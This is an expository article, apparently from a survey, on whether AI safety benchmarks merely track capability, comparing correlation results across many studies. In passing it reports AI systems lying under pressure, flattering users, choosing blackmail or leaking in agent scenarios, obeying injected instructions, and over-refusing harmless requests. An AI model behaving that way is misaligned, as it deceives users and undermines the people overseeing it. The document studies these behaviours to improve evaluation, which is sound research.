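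This estimate accounts for the amount of training data, which the number of parameters does not. Meta trained Llama-2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 8.4 × 10²³ operations, and the much smaller Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion, which took 7.2 × 10²³. The two chat models have almost the same capability score, 1.21 and 1.10. But the estimate leaves out data quality and all later tuning, so a base model and the chat model made from it have the same estimated compute.

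Compute figures or estimates were available for 21 of the 26 chat models. The two correlations in each row of the paper's tables therefore come from slightly different sets of models, and any difference between the correlations may be due to the five missing models.

Compute and the capability score rank models in nearly the same order, so compute is not an independent check on the score. Ren and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 96.5% between them for base models and a similarly strong one for chat models. A safety benchmark that closely tracks one will almost always track the other. In the main results for chat models, the capability and compute correlations differ by less than five points wherever the capability correlation is above 45% or below -60%. Seven benchmarks lie between those values, and for six of them the compute correlation is 16 to 26 points closer to zero. Such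 differences are possible because a weak correlation with one ranking places looser limits on the correlation with the other, even when the two rankings are nearly the same.

A safety benchmark and a capability battery may correlate because both use multiple-choice questions, a format some models handle badly. Correlating the safety benchmark with training compute helps address this objection, because the measure of compute doesn't involve a question format. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since models trained with more compute may also handle the format better, but it does show that the result doesn't depend entirely on which capability tests the researchers chose. The compute correlation is also closer to the practical worry about safetywashing, because developers can buy compute.

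### Why the slope matters too

Converting scores to ranks discards the size of every difference. In this invented example, five models take two safety tests:

| Capability rank | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 35 | 50.1 |
| 3 | 55 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 70 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 90 | 50.4 |

Both tests have a capability correlation of 1.0, but the slope, meaning the average rise in the safety score for each step in capability, is 17.5 points for test A and 0.1 for test B. A more capable model gets a much higher score on test A, and a developer could advertise the improvement. Scores on test B vary by less than half a point, which might be only noise.

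Ren and colleagues therefore say that a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when both its correlation and its slope are high. They describe the slope as high for ETHICS and low for MACHIAVELLI, because MACHIAVELLI scores hardly change from model to model. Another of their benchmarks, MoralChoice, has a correlation of 46.7% among chat models, but most models score close to 100% on it, leaving little room for improvement. Desai and colleagues excluded such cases in advance by dropping four benchmarks on which the gap between the best and median models was less than 0.05 on a normalised scale.

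Slopes are harder to compare than correlations because they depend on units. For TruthfulQA, Ren and colleagues give a slope of 30.8 for base models and 38.2 for chat models. These can't be percentage points per unit of the capability score, because the chat models' scores span more than 12 units and accuracy would have to rise by over 400 points. They probably describe the rise over the whole range of capability, which would be about 3 points per unit. The researcher should calculate slopes from the original safety scores. Ren and colleagues standardise these before computing correlations, which doesn't affect a ranking but would completely hide the contrast between tests A and B.

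### Partial correlation

Two safety tests can rank models alike simply because both follow capability. A partial correlation measures what the two tests still have in common after the researcher removes the part of each that capability predicts. Wang and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

1. Rank the models on both tests and on capability, giving tied models their average rank.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts each test's ranks from the capability ranks, and subtract the prediction from the actual rank. The remainder is the residual. A positive residual means that the model ranks higher on the test than its capability predicts.
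3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals.

The safety test in the Spearman example is test C here, and a second safety test, D, ranks the same five models 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. Test C correlates with capability at 0.8 and test D at 0.9, so the predicted ranks are 0.6 + 0.8 × capability rank for C and 0.3 + 0.9 × capability rank for D.

| Capability rank | Rank on C | Residual for C | Rank on D | Residual for D |
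|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.6 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 3 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0 | 2 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.2 | 4 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | −0.6 | 5 | +0.2 |

The raw correlation between C and D is 0.6, which looks like fair agreement between two measures of safety. The correlation between the residuals is −0.6. All the apparent agreement came from capability, and once capability is out of the way, the models that do better than expected on one test tend to do worse than expected on the other. (With five models, this could easily be chance.) Many textbooks use a shortcut that needs only the three pairwise correlations:

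(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.9) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.9²)) ≈ −0.46

The results differ because Wang and colleagues rank the residuals again before correlating them. This can change the result considerably in small panels, so a study should report which method it used.

Two safety benchmarks can also remain correlated after adjusting for capability. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of harmful compliance under jailbreaks, and found a partial correlation of +0.72 across 19 models. The correlation that their capability measure doesn't explain probably arises because both tests score whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

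A partial correlation removes only the capability that the researcher measured. Wang and colleagues use the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores, which reflects knowledge and reasoning on exam questions but not skill with tools or long-term planning. If two agent tests both reward skill with tools, that skill can remain in the residuals and look like shared safety. Errors in the capability measure also leave some of capability's influence in the residuals.

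For future work, Desai and colleagues suggest a broader version that removes the first principal component of all the benchmarks from each one. Most of their benchmarks are safety benchmarks, however, so that component could contain some of the safety differences researchers want to keep. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by computing their component from capability benchmarks alone.

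## What the correlations have shown

Ren and colleagues published the best-known capability correlations in 2024, for 26 chat models that today's leading models far surpass. The figures still matter because one team produced them all with the same method, and because later researchers compare their own results with them.

### The chat models of 2024

The table groups the results by outcome and gives them as decimals. A positive figure means that more capable models scored as safer.

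| Outcome | Safety benchmark | What it tests | Capability correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 0.888 | 0.916 |
| High | ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| High | ANLI | Logical relations between sentences, with trick examples | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| High | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.831 |
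| High | MT-Bench | Quality of replies in a conversation, graded by another model | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| High | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.777 | 0.772 |
| High | AdvGLUE | Language understanding despite typos and swapped words | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| High | Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) | Users' votes between two replies | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Moderate | AdvGLUE++ | The same as AdvGLUE, with stronger attacks | 0.458 | 0.485 |
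| Low | Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Low | CrowS-Pairs | Absence of stereotypes | 0.285 | 0.028 |
| Mildly negative | GCG jailbreaks | Resistance to computer-generated strings of characters | -0.284 | -0.092 |
| Mildly negative | Human jailbreaks | Resistance to 1,405 templates written by people | -0.314 | -0.152 |
| Mildly negative | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Absence of social bias | -0.373 | -0.175 |
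| Mildly negative | TAP jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts refined by another model | -0.428 | -0.225 |
| Moderately negative | MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text adventure games | -0.499 | -0.316 |
| Strongly negative | Sycophancy | Refusal to repeat the user's preferred answer | -0.668 | -0.668 |
| Strongly negative | WMDP, chemistry | Lack of hazardous knowledge | -0.811 | -0.830 |
| Strongly negative | WMDP, cybersecurity | Lack of hazardous knowledge | -0.860 | -0.857 |
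| Strongly negative | WMDP, biology | Lack of hazardous knowledge | -0.875 | -0.911 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks track capability. They name nine on which a developer can raise the score simply by building a more capable model, and these are the top nine of the table's 20 rows, or 45%. But three of the rows come from WMDP, and the three jailbreak tests all use the same list of harmful behaviours from HarmBench. If each of these groups counts as one benchmark, the share rises to nine of 16, or 56%. "Around half" is a fair summary, but the exact percentage depends on how the benchmarks are counted.

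The results for adversarial robustness are the most surprising, because tests with similar aims had very different correlations with capability. ANLI consists of examples that fooled the best models of its day, and more capable models have since learned to handle them. AdvGLUE adds typos and word swaps to an older set of language tasks called GLUE. Ren and colleagues found a capability correlation of 0.617 for the unaltered GLUE tasks, and adding the attacks did not weaken it. Among image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, has a correlation of 0.979 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to PGD, which makes tiny changes to an image to cause an error, has a correlation of -0.418.

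Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of adversarial examples may be more open to safetywashing than attacks computed during testing. That fits the image results but explains the language results less well, because the jailbreak prompts were also prepared in advance. A more likely explanation is that ANLI and AdvGLUE score models on giving correct answers, while jailbreak tests score them on refusing.

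### Why WMDP comes out negative

WMDP's correlation with general capability is negative by construction, because every correct answer lowers the model's safety score. Ren and colleagues considered this so obvious that they left out the list of opposing arguments they give for most other areas.

The size of the correlation, between 0.81 and 0.88, matters more than its sign. It is about the same as for ETHICS and QuALITY, so plain accuracy on WMDP would serve quite well as a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues say that tests like WMDP aren't prone to safetywashing, and they are right that a developer can't raise the safety score by training a larger model. But a very weak model will also look safe on WMDP, because it knows little about anything.

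The test is therefore most useful for comparing one model before and after its developer tries to remove hazardous knowledge. It does not measure whether a model would share what it knows, since a chat model may know the answers and still refuse to help someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the potential for weaponization rises with capability. That is reasonable if potential means knowledge, but the risk in practice also depends on refusal training and how easily people can get around it.

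### Tests of knowledge and tests of behaviour

Ren and colleagues found that tests of what a model knows, such as ETHICS, followed capability more closely than tests of what it tends to do, such as MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test. Much of the table fits this pattern. Apart from the two AdvGLUE tests, every benchmark with correct answers to hard questions has an absolute correlation of at least 0.77, while the correlations for tests of bias, sycophancy and jailbreak resistance range from -0.67 to 0.33. Larger models answer more questions correctly, but how a model responds to users and jailbreaks probably depends more on how its developer tuned it.

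Ren and colleagues warn that, without measurement, such distinctions "should never be relied upon or taken seriously". In their results, MT-Bench, which grades how a model behaves in a conversation, correlates with capability at 0.787, while AdvGLUE++, which has correct answers, reaches only 0.458. Scores for avoiding sycophancy, also a behaviour, correlate with capability more strongly than users' votes on Chatbot Arena do, but the correlation is negative. Someone who assumed that behaviour is independent of capability would miss that the larger models in this panel flattered users more.

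Benchmarks are also easy to sort into "knowledge" and "behaviour" after seeing the results, so the distinction is better tested on models and benchmarks that Ren and colleagues did not use. Several later studies provide evidence on this.

### 53 models on 48 benchmarks

In the broadest later study, from September 2026, Desai and colleagues tested 53 chat models from 31 families, with between half a billion and 685 billion parameters, on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They asked each question without worked examples and used a random sample of 1,000 questions from any benchmark longer than that.

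They then removed eight benchmarks whose rankings they didn't trust. Four were so easy that they didn't separate good models from average ones. The other four required free-text answers that matched a key exactly, so a model could know the answer but fail because of its wording. The team detected this by comparing its rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large evaluation project. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so a single swapped pair was enough to disqualify a benchmark. This filter is crude, but it targets a real problem. The removals left 48 benchmarks.

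Desai and colleagues labeled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of benchmarks, without calculating a capability score. If the labels are accurate, two tests of bias should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a test of reasoning.

Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The direction varied, and benchmarks of privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with capability, so more capable models looked less safe on them.

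The team also looked at individual answers. For a pair of benchmarks, it hid a fifth of the language models' answers and used two statistical models to predict whether they were correct. One gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. The team compared the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities hardly improve the AUC, the two benchmarks could be measuring the same thing.

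| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both capability | 0.012 |
| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour (scores reversed) and capability | 0.016 |
| Both from the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Desai and colleagues found that a single ability predicts answers to ethics and capability questions as well as it predicts answers to two sets of capability questions. This agrees closely with the correlation of 0.822 that Ren and colleagues found for ETHICS, even though the two studies used different models and methods. Separate abilities are usually more necessary for predicting answers to two benchmarks of the same safety concept than to an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark.

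Ren and colleagues found that bias benchmarks correlate weakly with capability, while Desai and colleagues found that they correlate more with capability than with each other. These findings can both be true because bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with each other that even a modest correlation with capability is larger. The 2026 collection also includes accuracy on BBQ, which Ren and colleagues left out of their main bias results because it mostly tests reading.

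DecodingTrust-Fair shows how capability can lower a model's score on a bias benchmark. It gives the model a person's age, education, race, gender and other details, and asks whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model loses points if its predictions differ between groups. Desai and colleagues point out that a model with more knowledge of historical inequality may make more unequal predictions, and so look more biased. Scores on the benchmark correlate negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than they correlate with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation strength was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24).

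Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, and the main findings held in both groups. The ethics result, at least, is therefore unlikely to apply only to the older models.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Desai and colleagues found that refusal and over-refusal are inversely related. This is the clearest new result, because the 2024 study had no over-refusal tests. In Desai and colleagues' analysis of individual answers, treating the two as separate abilities helped more than it did for any other pair of concepts. Part of that gain reflects the inverse relation, since a single ability can't push two scores in opposite directions. Over-refusal also doesn't seem to be just a measure of general capability. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its average correlation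 with other over-refusal benchmarks was 0.52 to 0.62 higher than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

An independent study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), found the same trade-off in a larger panel. The researchers collected answers from 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks and used an item response model to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every question.

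One factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team chose three factors and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusal, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of the harder over-refusal questions (between -0.67 and -0.77). The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

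Averaging these benchmarks into one safety score therefore combines measures that trade off against each other, and the average will hide how indiscriminate refusal harms users with harmless questions.

The three factors may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored, because they divide the benchmarks exactly by scoring method. The four benchmarks in the refusal group all use a language model as the judge. The two in the truthfulness group, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, use smaller trained scoring models, and the two in the contextual harm group search the reply for particular strings of text. The team also says that it can't cleanly decide between two factors and three.

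Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report correlations with capability, so their results don't directly show whether any factor follows it. The truthfulness factor is the obvious candidate, because TruthfulQA closely followed capability in 2024. But that result was for the multiple-choice version, and the models in this study wrote their own answers.

### Agents

Most of these benchmarks involve a single reply from the model. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published an audit of safety benchmarks for agents. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, made by nine organisations, and ran each safety benchmark with its official code. They measured capability as the average of a model's results on 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions.

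They compared this measure with three outcomes that don't come from the benchmarks under audit:

| Outcome | How the team measured it | Models | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 40 retail customer-service tasks, each lasting several turns | 20 | +0.60 |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaking | 100 decisions in fictional scenarios | 21 | -0.44 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 50 forbidden requests, each in three jailbreak templates | 21 | +0.08 |

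More knowledgeable models did better on the tasks, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks and tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks. Among the 20 models with results for both task success and misconduct, the correlations of knowledge with these two measures differed by 1.00 (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48). This difference is much better supported than the misconduct correlation of -0.44 alone, which shrank when the team later added more models.

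Some models differed greatly from the trend. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini did so in only 1% despite having the highest GPQA score in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues also list the scores of 18 models on AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. The Spearman correlation with GPQA accuracy, calculated from those scores, is about 0.1 for safety on AgentHarm and 0.3 for robustness on InjecAgent. Both would count as low by the 40% limit that Ren and colleagues used. The correlation for R-Judge, in which models judge records of other agents, can be high or low depending on the metric.

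*PropensityBench* went further and tried to remove capability from the test itself. In each of its 5,874 scenarios, an agent has a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions clearly forbid the harmful tool. The safe tool always returns an error, which the agent is told is not its fault, and messages then put increasing pressure on the agent to finish. The harmful tool needs no inputs, so even a weak model can use it, and choosing it depends more on inclination than on skill.

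Models' safety on *PropensityBench* had a Pearson correlation of about 0.10 with their LMArena ratings. LMArena measures capability imperfectly because users also vote for style. Still, the low correlation is what the benchmark was designed to produce.

### Honesty and accuracy

TruthfulQA had one of the highest capability correlations in 2024, and Ren and colleagues argued that it measured accuracy rather than honesty. A better test of honesty would check whether a model says what it "believes", even if the belief is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attempts this.

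In one study, researchers asked a model a neutral factual question three times, then asked two related questions. If all the answers were consistent, they treated the answer as the model's belief. They then gave the model a prompt that pressured it to say something else. A statement that contradicted the belief counted as a lie, and the honesty score was the share of cases without a lie. A separate accuracy score measured whether the belief matched the facts.

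Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, training compute had a Spearman correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and -0.599 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also more likely to contradict their own knowledge. The honesty correlation is close to the compute correlation of -0.668 that Ren and colleagues found for sycophancy, which also involves saying what somebody wants to hear.

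Some of the negative correlation, however, may come from the scoring rule. When a model's answers were inconsistent, the researchers concluded that it had no settled belief and so could not have lied. They also found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. Smaller models therefore had fewer chances to be caught lying, which would raise their honesty scores even if they were no more honest. It is unclear how much of the -0.599 this explains.

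### When weak models look safe

The same difficulty affects many tests of behaviour. On AgentHarm, for example, an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. If weak models fail more often, their incompetence will raise their safety scores and lower the correlation between safety and capability.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) scored competence and judgement separately for eight models that operate a phone on a user's behalf. It recorded whether a model produced any relevant action at a risky moment and, if so, whether that action was safe. General performance on phone tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.906 with producing a relevant action, but only 0.239 with choosing a safe one.

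Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 did almost equally well on ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but when they took a relevant action at a risky moment, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. The correlation of 0.239 is much less certain than this contrast. With eight models, a standard 95% interval runs from about -0.56 to +0.81, so the correlation across phone agents in general could still be strong.

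By contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents that operate computers plan long tasks, found that models which followed instructions better tended to act more safely. This held even though the researchers also left out runs that failed for lack of skill. The trend was clearest for companies' closed models. As the researchers acknowledge, those models probably also receive more safety tuning, so the benefit may not come from capability itself. The paper shows the trend in a chart but gives no coefficient.

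Very small models pose a different problem, because their replies may be neither safe nor harmful. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 models with between 124 million and 4 billion parameters on five sets of safety tests. For most of the sets, an automated judge gave 1 for a safe reply, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one. A model that responds to a dangerous request with gibberish gets 0.5, more than it would for a fluent harmful answer.

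In a 16-model comparison, one judge labelled 55% of replies on HarmBench ambiguous, compared with 6% on Simple Safety Tests, which consists of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests. The label was more common among replies that were less fluent, less coherent and less relevant to the request. Shaik and colleagues call this a capability-safety confound, because part of the score depends on whether the model can write a reply clear enough to judge.

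The treatment of ambiguous replies also affects rankings. The team tried several reasonable methods, such as counting them all as safe, counting them all as harmful or leaving them out. Between the highest and lowest result, a model's rank moved by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench and 0.75 on Simple Safety Tests.

Model size predicted neither ambiguity nor safety well. Parameter count had a Pearson correlation of -0.27 with the share of ambiguous replies and 0.10 with the average safety score, and neither was statistically significant. Instruction tuning was more closely related to ambiguity (-0.49). These results are compatible with the higher correlations in other studies, because the panel covers a narrow range of sizes and parameter count is a poorer guide to capability than a score based on many tests. They also show that capability can influence a safety score through the quality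 of the writing, even where larger models aren't reliably safer.

### Where old and new results agree

Several of the 2024 findings now have a counterpart from other models and methods:

| Property | Ren and colleagues, 2024 | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | TruthfulQA 0.81 | Accuracy on *The MASK Benchmark* 0.87, against compute |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS 0.82 | One ability fits both ethics and capability questions (Desai and colleagues) |
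| Flattery and lying | Sycophancy -0.67 | Honesty on *The MASK Benchmark* -0.60, against compute |
| Misconduct by agents | MACHIAVELLI -0.50 | Blackmail and leaking -0.44 (Wang and colleagues); *PropensityBench* about 0.10 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | -0.43 to -0.28 | +0.08 (Wang and colleagues) |
| Bias | -0.37 to 0.33 | More closely related to capability tests than to each other (Desai and colleagues) |

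Tests of factual accuracy and moral knowledge correlate most strongly with general capability, and the correlation is strong in every study that has examined them. A high score on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a developer has done anything specific to improve safety.

Most of the later studies also find that more capable models don't reliably behave better, with *LPS-Bench* the main exception. They disagree on whether more capable models behave worse or about the same. The negative correlations for flattery and lying are fairly large, but those for jailbreaks and misconduct by agents range from strongly negative to slightly positive.

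The sign of the correlation between capability and harmful behaviour may depend on the situation a test sets up. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, in three environments where harmful behaviour could emerge. It then correlated a measure of that behaviour with the models' capability scores. The correlation was clearly different from zero in all three environments, but negative in one and positive in the other two. If changing the environment can reverse the sign, one behavioural benchmark can't establish how capability affects behaviour in general.

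The few results so far for the newest models fit the pattern. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) uses scenarios about human rights in everyday life and scores 15 recent models on capability and on how well they avoid physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score, 1.06 points above Kimi K2.6, but was barely better at avoiding harm.

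## How the choice of benchmarks and scoring rules changes the result

A capability correlation is computed from one particular score, and most benchmarks can be scored in several ways. Researchers choose which part of a dataset to report, how to turn answers into a number, how to handle answers that make no sense, and which capability tests to compare against. Some of these choices change whether a benchmark appears to track capability, even when the models' answers stay the same.

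### Two ways to measure calibration

If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70 of them will be right. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. The Brier score takes the probability that a model gives each answer option, subtracts 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and averages the squared differences. The root-mean-square calibration error squares the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy at each confidence level, averages the squares and takes the square root. Lower is better for both, so the team subtracted each from 1 before correlating it with accuracy.

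Across chat models on MMLU, the Brier score has a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while RMS calibration error has a correlation of 0.201. For image classifiers on ImageNet, the correlations are 0.985 and 0.152. A better Brier score for a new model may therefore reflect little more than higher accuracy.

The cause is arithmetic. Take a simplified Brier score that looks only at the answer the model chose. Let c be the model's confidence and a the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. Then, averaging over all levels of confidence,

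Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first term is the RMS calibration error squared. The second is the refinement term, which doesn't involve confidence at all. In this invented example, each of three models has the same confidence in all its answers:

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error squared | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
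| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but has the worst Brier score because it is so often wrong. From best to worst, the Brier score ranks the models B, C, A, and so does accuracy. The RMS calibration error ranks them A, B, C.

In this simplified version, the refinement term is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks with accuracy only above that point. Weak models often score below 50% on a four-option test, so their refinement term can grow as they improve. The full Brier score avoids this problem because it covers every option. With four options, its refinement term is 0.188 for a model that guesses blindly and 0.167 for a calibrated model that is right half the time and spreads its remaining probability evenly.

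Temperature tuning, which rescales all of a model's confidence levels with one fitted number, sharpens the contrast. After tuning, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy on MMLU rises to 0.999, while the RMS calibration error's correlation falls to -0.082. This is expected because tuning removes much of the calibration error and leaves mostly refinement. But the RMS error is sometimes related to accuracy. Before tuning, its correlation on PIQA is 0.479, above the 0.4 limit that Ren and colleagues use for a low correlation.

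The study exists as a preprint, the source of the figures used so far, and as a conference paper. In the conference paper, Ren and colleagues report that the Brier score rises slightly with capability, which they interpret as growing overconfidence. This contradicts the preprint, where more capable models get better Brier scores. Perhaps one plot had its axis reversed.

The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, because the model's accuracy hardly changes. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep limiting it to that use. They point to research on corrupted images, where early metrics controlled for capability and later work gradually moved away from them. They would rather build the control into the metric, as the RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term.

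### A test that rewards always raising the alarm

In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. The version that Wang and colleagues used has 571 records, of which 301 (52.7%) are unsafe. The official metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches).

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe records, p. Its F1 is therefore

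2p / (1 + p) = (2 × 0.527) / 1.527 = 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree. Wang and colleagues then correlated four metrics, computed from the same answers, with scores on two capability tests:

| R-Judge metric | What it rewards | Score for always answering "unsafe" | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
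|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Catching unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of recall and specificity | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | Catching unsafe records | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | Recognising harmless records | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Judged by F1, R-Judge looks like another capability test. Judged by specificity, it looks almost independent of capability.

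Balanced accuracy correlates with MMLU far more strongly than recall or specificity does alone, probably because models differ in how readily they label a record unsafe. A model that does so readily gets high recall and low specificity, and a model that rarely does so gets the reverse. Averaging the two scores cancels much of this difference and leaves the ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones, which more knowledgeable models tend to have.

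F1 corrects less well for a model's tendency to favour one label. The published figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B caught practically every unsafe record but recognised only 4% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones. Both have an F1 of about 0.70. Specificity has the opposite weakness, since a model that calls everything harmless gets a perfect score.

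The choice of metric can also change how R-Judge relates to other safety tests. After adjusting for capability, avoiding blackmail and leaks correlates at +0.41 with specificity on R-Judge and at -0.46 with recall. With only 18 models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

### Several scores from one benchmark

Many benchmarks come in parts, or allow several metrics, and the parts can relate to capability very differently. These are some of the Ren and colleagues results for chat models:

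| Benchmark | Part or metric | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Questions with enough information (disambiguated) | 0.768 |
| | Questions without enough information (ambiguous) | -0.373 |
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | 0.812 |
| | Written answers, truthful and informative | 0.729 |
| | Written answers, truthful only | 0.328 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | In dialogues | 0.892 |
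| | In question answering | 0.184 |
| ETHICS | All parts together | 0.822 |
| | Deontology (duties and excuses) | 0.388 |
| Discrim-Eval | Largest gap for any group | 0.332 |
| | Gap between people under 60 and people aged 60 | -0.432 |

Every benchmark in the table except Discrim-Eval has one score above 0.7 and another below 0.4. The combined ETHICS score correlates more strongly with capability than any of its five parts does, probably because the quirks of the parts partly cancel out. The highest correlation among the parts is 0.750, for utilitarianism.

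In their main results, Ren and colleagues score Discrim-Eval by the largest gap between groups. More capable models look slightly fairer on that measure, but less fair on the gap between people under 60 and people aged 60.

#### The two halves of BBQ

The high correlation for the disambiguated half is expected, since BBQ includes those questions as a reading control. The correlation of -0.373 for the ambiguous half is doubtful, because Ren and colleagues give +0.29 for chat models in the conference paper. That paper uses slightly different models and capability tests, but the correlations for most other benchmarks hardly changed. The preprint's appendix also gives -0.373 for a different bias test, Simple Cooccurrence Bias, so a copying error is possible. Both correlations are weaker than the 40% limit, so BBQ's ambiguous half still counts as weakly related to capability, but it is unclear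 whether more capable models do better or worse on it.

MACHIAVELLI shows the same problem more clearly. Its three correlations for chat models are between -0.46 and -0.53 in the preprint and between +0.46 and +0.55 in the conference paper. The sizes match so closely that the team must have reversed the direction of the score in one version. The preprint presents more capable models as behaving worse in the games, while the conference paper presents them as less power-seeking. MACHIAVELLI is poor evidence for either view until somebody settles which direction is right.

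Desai and colleagues tested BBQ's accuracy score in another way, with what they call a relabelling test:

1. Take the average strength of the correlations between BBQ accuracy and the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs.
2. Do the same with the other bias benchmarks.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. A positive result means that the benchmark has more in common with reasoning than with bias.
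4. Repeat the calculation on 5,000 resampled sets of model families to see how much the result varies.

The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This supports treating BBQ accuracy as a reasoning score, as does an earlier factor analysis. But the test is relative, and bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so almost any bias benchmark that involves some reading could pass it. The strong correlation between the disambiguated half and capability is more direct evidence.

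#### TruthfulQA in two formats

TruthfulQA's best-known result comes from its multiple-choice version, in which a model picks the one true answer from a list. In the other version, the model writes a sentence or two and GPT-4o judges whether the answer is true. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful because it contains no falsehood, so the benchmark also has a combined score that credits only answers that are both true and informative.

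For chat models, truthfulness alone has a capability correlation of 0.328, while the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness has a correlation of 0.729. Evasive answers probably explain much of the difference, because a weak model can avoid falsehoods by giving noncommittal answers but needs knowledge to be both truthful and informative. For base models, the correlation is higher for truthfulness alone (0.747) than for the combined score (0.496), so evasiveness also varies with the type of model.

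A researcher could cite the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA to argue that it measures only accuracy, or the scores for truthful written answers to argue the opposite. The combined score seems the fairest of the three for most purposes, since a model that never answers isn't much use. It tracks capability nearly as closely as multiple choice does.

### When a failed attempt counts as safe

AgentHarm gives an agent multi-step harmful tasks and the tools to carry them out. Each task has a list of grading criteria, such as whether the agent called the right tool with the right details. The harm score is the share of criteria the agent meets, averaged over the tasks. Wang and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a safety score.

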